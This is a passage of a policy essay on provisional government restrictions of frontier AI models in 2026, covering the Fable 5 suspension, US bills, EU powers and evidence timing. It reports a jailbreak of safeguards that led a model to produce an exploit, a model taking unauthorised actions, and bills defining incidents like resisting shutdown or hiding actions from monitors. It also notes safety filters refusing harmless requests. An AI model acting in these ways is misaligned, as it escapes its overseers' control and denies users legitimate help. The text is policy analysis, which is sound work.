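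The limit lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a single underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards.

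The release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The company therefore had a strong commercial reason to judge the safeguards ready. Outside testing reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it, since Anthropic still made the final decision.

The filters also blocked many harmless requests from users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its reviewer asked "What is protein?", the question was passed to a weaker model. Anthropic had also secretly limited how much Fable 5 would help with AI research. A day after the release, it stopped hiding these limits and said it would tell affected users when it switched them to the weaker model.

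### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI a week before Fable 5 came out. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model could let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer would then release the model to "trusted partners", chosen with the government, before any broad release.

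Participation was voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence and contains no penalties for staying out. They thought a company that declined might still be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to other firms' models. The order set a time limit for the review but gave officials no power to stop a release if they found something dangerous.

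Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought this was too weak. On 10 June he called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the government used a different power to restrict Anthropic's models.

### How the June suspension began

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company would need a licence "until further notice" to provide the Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

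The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns about such weaknesses. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the letter referred to the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

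Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a rule against exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. The other lets the Commerce Department set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security, so the directive was provisional in its legal basis as well as its effect.

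Anthropic complied and objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that no safeguard could stop every possible bypass, and that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt almost all new releases. It still supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

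### Tests, a new classifier and the lifting of the ban

Anthropic then tested whether other models, some of them much weaker, could reproduce the findings in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

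If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get, and taking Fable 5 offline did little to keep the ability from foreign intelligence services. But the results cover only what the Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably ask whether the method might expose something more serious. Anthropic said it did not, though it had the strongest commercial interest in saying so.

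On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the directive by exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. The difference makes sense because the government knew the organisations that would get Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

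Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The new classifier also mistakenly refused ordinary programming requests more often.

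The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, according to a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of computing power.

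### The dispute over the directive

Supporters of the suspension could point to Anthropic's own public warning in April that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous for general release. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, also said Amodei had come to Washington and basically described a "cyber weapon". After these warnings, the government had reason to react quickly to a report that the safeguards had failed. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model, with both civilian and military uses, is exactly the kind of product they exist to govern. Fable 5 also ran on computers under Anthropic's control, so the company could switch it off and on again.

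Many security specialists thought the evidence was too weak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The suspension also took the model away from cybersecurity defenders. Some European lawmakers called the United States' ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI.

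The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export unless the technology or source code itself was transferred. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter targeted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers might release. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

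Some critics also suspected retaliation, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the critics' case most fully. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits set by Congress.

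A short suspension seems defensible given what officials knew on 12 June, since they could not yet tell how far the bypass went. The case for keeping Fable 5 offline until the end of the month is weaker, because Anthropic had shown that other models could do the same things, and it would depend on evidence that the government has not made public.

### The directive against the eight parts

The June directive had some of the eight parts of a provisional obligation, and officials and Anthropic improvised others during the 18 days.

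| Part | Did the directive have it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly | Officials acted on a report of a bypass, but the letter did not describe it and no rule set how serious a bypass had to be |
| Interim burden | Yes | Anthropic needed a licence for all foreign users, and in practice took both models offline |
| Clock | No | The requirement applied "until further notice" |
| Duty to produce evidence | Not stated | Anthropic ran tests and built a classifier because it wanted the models back |
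| Reviewer | Partly | The Commerce Department reviewed its own decision, with tests by its own centre |
| Final determination | Mostly | The department ended the requirement by letter but kept the right to reimpose it |
| Settlement | Partly | The department lifted the limit, but the decision included no payment for lost sales or disruption |
| Default rule | Only by implication | Without a decision, the licence requirement would have continued |

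The department took 18 days to reach a decision that drug and pesticide regulators have sometimes put off for more than ten years. Incentives explain much of the difference. Anthropic lost sales every day the models were offline, and it could retrain a classifier in two weeks, whereas a drug company cannot repeat a clinical trial that quickly. The lack of a deadline would have mattered much more if the weakness had been harder to fix. The EU's provisional ban on beef hormones shows how long such a measure can last when nobody is in a hurry to end it.

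The lack of a deadline also gave the government bargaining power. Anthropic's commitments covered future models, although the directive arose from a weakness in one model already on sale. The commitments may be good, and the company presented several as extensions of existing work. But a company whose main product is offline will agree to terms it might otherwise contest, as Canadian lumber producers did to get most of their deposits back.

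The weakest part was the trigger, because companies and officials had no agreed measure of how bad a bypass was. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun to draft one. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, and depends on four questions:

- How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
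- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker discover it?

Anthropic's draft puts a bypass at level 0 if the answer to the first question is that an attacker gains nothing, whatever the other answers. The Amazon finding would presumably get that score, based on Anthropic's own tests. A government would have reason to be wary of a scale that the regulated company wrote after the event, but it could adopt or amend one in advance.

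The draft also shows why such a restriction needs a review date. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a bypass that let a model find it then would have been serious. The same bypass scores 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. As other models improve, a restriction on one model can lose its purpose even if that model has not changed.

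### GPT-5.6 and a request that was hard to refuse

On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the limits on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. It had planned a general launch but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold, but it acknowledged that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

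Accounts differ on how much control the government had. AsiaOne reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, while OpenAI said it had shared the participants' names with the government. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, after 12 days, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

This provisional permission was not legally required, so OpenAI could in theory have refused the arrangement, but the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress regards that example as an implicit threat, and OpenAI said it did not want the process to become the long-term default. The limited preview was still milder than the suspension, because it allowed some use and some evidence gathering to continue and did not take a product away from people who already relied on it.

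Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was choosing who got access "company by company", with no law or oversight. A startup might have found the same request much harder to accept than OpenAI did, since a preview with 20 customers brings in little money.

### A review framework that nobody can read

The administration finished its voluntary review framework on 1 August, within the 60 days. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials then went through it with staff from large technology companies.

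Most of what the public knows about the White House's AI vetting policy comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it would cover the top American models and exempt models with open weights. Open models were less capable than the top American ones at the time, so the exemption spared small developers a review that might have found little. The exemption is harder to justify if open models catch up, since nobody can recall published weights.

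More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their main argument, that the largest companies know the rules while smaller competitors have to guess. Officials may have good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons do not justify hiding how long a review lasts, whether a decision can be contested or who makes it.

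The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework (*Complaint*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but they disclosed very little of the framework, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Around the end of October, the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has set conditions on any release since August, or how it would decide to lift them.

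### What companies have held back since August

The developers have continued to limit their own releases. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra. Anthropic reported that it had no plans to release a stronger model, "Model 2", although its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Limiting release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does little about dangers that could arise inside the company, such as a model acting without permission.

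In late July, Anthropic disclosed two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, and it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its previous work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). This is one of the few company limits with a stated test for ending it, though Anthropic both set the test and judged the result.

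On 30 November Anthropic announced further limits. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. And it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). A pause on releases does not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a stronger one, and the 14-day wait addresses that danger.

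Amodei said that no incident prompted the training delay and that its purpose was to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

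The delay at least has a review date. Anthropic is waiting for better alignment and better security around its model weights, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished a round of training and would have spent the time on other work anyway. Another thought that someone inside the company would expose a false claim made so publicly.

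Outsiders may be able to check such claims in future. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access similar to an employee's. According to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Until such a rule exists, Anthropic's limits don't stop its competitors from continuing.

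## What would current and proposed laws allow a government to do provisionally?

Congress has not passed a law that lets the government stop a dangerous frontier model, which is partly why the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic in June 2026. Several bills would grant this power. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which a bipartisan group introduced in the House on 23 July, comes closest to a full provisional obligation. EU authorities can already restrict some AI products provisionally, while California and New York mostly require developers to disclose information.

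### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

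The Secretary could issue a provisional order before any technical assessment, and would need only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary could skip this step but would have to explain why in writing. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis.

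A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and a final order after 90. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. If the developer requests a hearing on 11 March, the decision is due by 10 April and the order lapses on 15 April. If it requests one on 2 March, it should have a decision by 1 April, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision. A final order issued on 14 April runs until 13 July unless renewed.

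If the department missed the April deadline, it could lose its power to restrict a model that really was dangerous. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot repeat a provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule puts strong pressure on officials to decide, which many of the older schemes did not, but 45 days may not be enough to assess the danger.

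Every order must describe the conduct or circumstances behind the risk "with reasonable particularity" and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the developer could remove the danger by making a change, the order must describe it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The June letter to Anthropic would not have met these requirements.

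An order can also apply only to particular users, uses or forms of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could let known security teams keep using a model but bar the public from it until the developer installed a better classifier.

### Evidence, courts and compensation

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. The bill does not define "adequate evidence," but federal procurement rules use the same term for the evidence needed to suspend a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. This fairly low standard suits an urgent decision, but the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints and who cannot block an order.

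Outside evidence would come mainly from independent verification organisations, which the government would license to assess the largest developers. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Smaller frontier developers would be subject to emergency orders but would not have to hire a verifier, so the Secretary may know less about their models.

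The verifiers can lose their licences if models they approved turn out to have inadequate protections, which gives them a reason to report problems. But the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so they have little financial reason to be careful beyond keeping their licences.

The bill may leave unclear whether a defence like Anthropic's would succeed. The company's main defence in June was that other AI models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so another model's answers would not qualify. Elsewhere, however, the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a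 rival's public model is available to everyone. A court might have to decide which reading applies.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer would never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the provisional order had been justified.

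Section 8 has no provision for compensating a developer that the government wrongly restricted. If a model earns $5 million a day and a provisional order keeps it offline for the full 45 days, the developer loses $225 million in sales. Nobody repays that loss if the order then lapses because the evidence was weak. In England, a private company that obtained an injunction on equally weak evidence would normally have to compensate its opponent.

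If an official restricts a model because of imminent catastrophic risk without using section 8, the restriction is unenforceable and the developer can sue to stop it. But this protection covers only restrictions based at least substantially on that risk. An administration could still restrict a model under export law by saying that it wanted to keep the model from foreign military intelligence, as the administration did in June.

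### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut it down. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power.

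The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, could order a shutdown or a milder step only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage also counts. Several of these require no injury or financial loss, so the government could sometimes act before a disaster. But a report that people might misuse a model would probably not justify an order.

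The definition also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". This could matter a great deal because OpenAI's own testing led to the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation into OpenAI's role. A government lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once it reaches another company's computers, but clarifying the bill would be simpler.

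An order under this bill has no expiry date and no stated conditions for ending it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request is denied if the Secretary does not reply within five days. Asking for reconsideration does not pause the order, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The company has 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The bill provides no compensation.

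This makes the kill switch more like a product recall than a provisional obligation, since officials must first decide that something has gone wrong. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators find out what happened. But the government has no duty to reconsider the shutdown after they do. If the model could be made safe, its developer would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to lift the order.

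### Provisional measures in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants, and the general-purpose models that many of them run on. National authorities can investigate a system they have sufficient reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, they give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not act adequately, the authorities must take provisional measures to restrict the system or remove it from the national market.

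The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified under the Act. If somebody objects, the Commission should decide within six months of the notification whether the measure was justified. If it was, the restriction extends to the whole EU; otherwise it must end. The periods fall to 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

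A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse without a decision, while a European measure becomes settled if nobody objects. The European rule suits a clear breach that a company has ignored, and it spares the Commission from reviewing uncontroversial cases. It is less suitable for an uncertain danger, since other countries may stay silent simply because they know little about the product.

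The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers over them began in August 2026. It can request that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office also has the powers of a national authority over the product.

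These model powers are not provisional in structure, because the Act does not set an expiry date for a restriction or require a second decision once more evidence arrives. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. This could settle a case quickly, but it could also give the regulator the kind of bargaining power that Anthropic faced while its models were offline. The Act has no compensation scheme. A company can seek damages under general EU law, but only if the public authority committed a sufficiently serious breach.

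### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 gives it no power to suspend a model.

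New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. Both laws can supply evidence that a provisional scheme would need, but they let developers decide whether to limit their models.

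California also passed two laws on outside assessment in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors a year later. LaCasse notes that neither includes a kill switch. An earlier bill, SB 1047, did, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Models that cannot be recalled

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered a power to stop AI models and the problem of releases that cannot be reversed in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*. The committee can only recommend changes, and the government normally has two months to respond.

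The American bills deal with irreversible release only in part. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order covers modified versions of a model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights independently could probably keep using them. The Secretary could stop a developer from publishing the weights, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk before the release.

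The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that provide access through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. A developer that only publishes weights may fall outside the Act, and could not shut down other people's copies in any case.

### How the powers compare

The table covers laws and bills that let a government restrict a model or product. It leaves out SB 53 and RAISE, which do not.

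| Part | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | EU national measures | European Commission's powers over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | A risky product breaks the rules and its maker does not correct it | A breach of the model rules or a serious systemic risk |
| Standard of proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard | An evaluation that finds a breach | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; orders to reduce a risk need a serious, substantiated concern |
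| Clock | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None for the order; five days to reconsider it | Three months for objections; six months for a disputed case | None for a restriction |
| Reviewer | Commerce Secretary, then a federal court | Homeland Security Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Other member states and the Commission, with access to courts | The Commission, then the EU courts |
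| Way out | Meet the stated conditions, or show that the risk has passed | Petition the Secretary or win in court | Correct the fault, or have the measure found unjustified | Comply, or agree binding commitments |
| Compensation | None in section 8 | None | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| Default rule | The order lapses | The order continues | The measure stands if nobody objects | The restriction continues |

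### Support, opposition and the 2026 midterms

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

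The July bill limited the ban to state laws on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, but gave it no end date. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law as targets of the ban. The changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but still asked for improvements. Obernolte argued that it would protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers clear rules.

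Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats still considered the bill a nonstarter because it would override the states, and that party leaders were annoyed that Trahan had gone over their heads. Developers have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since complying with several overlapping laws costs money without necessarily making anyone safer. But a state that gives up its own law loses protection if the federal one proves weak. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the bill in October and supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

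The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill the current Congress has not passed will expire when it ends on 3 January 2027.

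Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months. Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. They would also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, which would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

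By early December, Congress had three main proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is ordinary licensing. If the regulator is slow, the developer has to keep waiting, whereas under the July FRONTIER Act a late decision frees the developer.

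The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let the government limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable, much like the adaptive speed limit that some economists recommend. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could stop a model before it had the standards and inspectors meant to guide that decision.

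## Would evidence about a frontier model arrive in time to settle anything?

Evidence about common problems, such as unsafe answers and weak safeguards, can arrive within weeks of a model's release. Evidence about a rare catastrophe may not arrive while the model is in use, because a year can easily pass without a disaster even if the danger is serious. A customs office waiting for an exporter's accounts knows that the accounts exist, but a regulator waiting for proof that a frontier model is safe often can't be sure that such proof exists.

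### What use after release shows

Public use soon shows how people misuse a model, where its safeguards fail and what accidents it causes. The government restricted Fable 5 over a reported bypass only three days after the model's release.

Frequent problems are also easy to measure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous medical answer in one conversation in 10,000. A million conversations would contain about 100 such answers, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If a new safeguard halved the rate, the drop would be clear within the next million conversations.

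Someone still has to collect the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish among data on where firms have installed a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. Developers hold much of the usage data and publish only summaries of it. Reports of harm go to incompatible databases, and reporting is voluntary.

Testers can measure some safeguard failures without waiting for the public to encounter them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the institute's staff tried to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. They could bypass every system they tested, but the time they needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A regulator could ask for such results before deciding whether to allow a release.

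Other harms leave little trace in a developer's records. A developer can see a question about growing a virus but not what the user does later in a laboratory. It sees nothing when someone runs a copy of the model on their own computer. Ziosi and colleagues discuss hidden marks in a model's output that would let investigators trace it to its source, but these raise unresolved privacy problems.

### A year without a disaster

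If a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is the same every month, a year without one rules out only monthly chances above about 22%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. At 22%, the model would get through a year without a catastrophe about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), and at higher chances it would do so less often.

The table applies the same calculation to the time limits and typical durations of other schemes.

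| Time without a catastrophe | Where that length comes from | Monthly chance it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | Above 86% |
| 4 months | Normal limit on a provisional dumping duty | Above 53% |
| 12 months | Normal limit on a dumping investigation | Above 22% |
| 18 months | Absolute limit on a dumping investigation | Above 15% |
| 4.5 years | Median time to settle a European conditional cancer approval | Above 5% |
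| 25 years | No existing scheme | Above 1% |

Even a 1% monthly chance amounts to about 11% a year. A regulator could pool the records of ten models to collect 120 months of experience in one year, which would lower the monthly limit to about 2.5%. But this works only if the models are alike, and older models' records would provide little evidence about abilities that only the newest one has.

A regulator that starts from an estimate of the danger, as Acemoglu and Lensman do, also learns slowly. In their example, one year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen from 20% to only about 19%.

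Engineers face the same problem with nuclear reactors, which rarely melt down. They break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. Ziosi and colleagues describe researchers who are adapting this method to AI, for example by estimating how much a model helps at each stage of a cyberattack. Suppose tests show that an attacker with the model has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, a 20% chance of turning it into a working attack and a 10% chance of getting past the victim's defences. If the steps are independent, the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding.

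Testers can measure such steps in weeks. But an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the others, so multiplying the average chances of success at each step could understate the danger. The method also covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of. Where records are sparse, analysts have to rely on expert judgement, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the limits of that approach underexplored for frontier AI.

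### Models change faster than trials finish

An anti-dumping investigation normally has to finish within a year, and a drug with accelerated approval in the United States typically takes three to four years to get regular approval. A frontier model may be its developer's best for only a few months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly in July and had released Astra by November. If a developer replaced its best model every four months, a regulator that took a year over each decision would rule on a model just as its third successor came out, and one that took four years would rule as the twelfth came out.

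A finding about a model can still be useful after a newer one has replaced it, because customers may go on using the old model and its successors often have the same safeguards. If the regulator finds that the old model helped people build weapons, a stronger successor probably does too. A finding that the old model was harmless is much less informative about the successor, which may have new abilities. Delay therefore reduces the usefulness of evidence of safety more than that of evidence of danger, but a developer needs evidence of safety to get an interim restriction lifted.

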